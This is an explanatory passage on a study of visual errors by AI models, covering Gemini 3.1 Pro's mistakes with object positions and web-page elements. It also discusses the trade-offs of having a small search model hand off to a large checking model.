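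Gupta and colleagues also examined the types of mistakes made by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In robotics, 65% of its wrong answers confused the relative positions of objects. On web pages, 78% came from failing to locate the right button or field, so software agents that work from screenshots have a similar problem. The model rarely misunderstood the task. The percentages are approximate because Gemini sorted the answers and people reviewed only a sample.

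An agent could use less compute by searching with a small, fast model and calling a large one only when the small model reports the goal. The large model would then run a few times per search instead of at every step, and it could remove many of the false alarms. But Astra's lead over the fine-tuned model came mostly from small objects that the fine-tuned model had missed, and a checker that runs only after a detection would never run on the frames with those misses.
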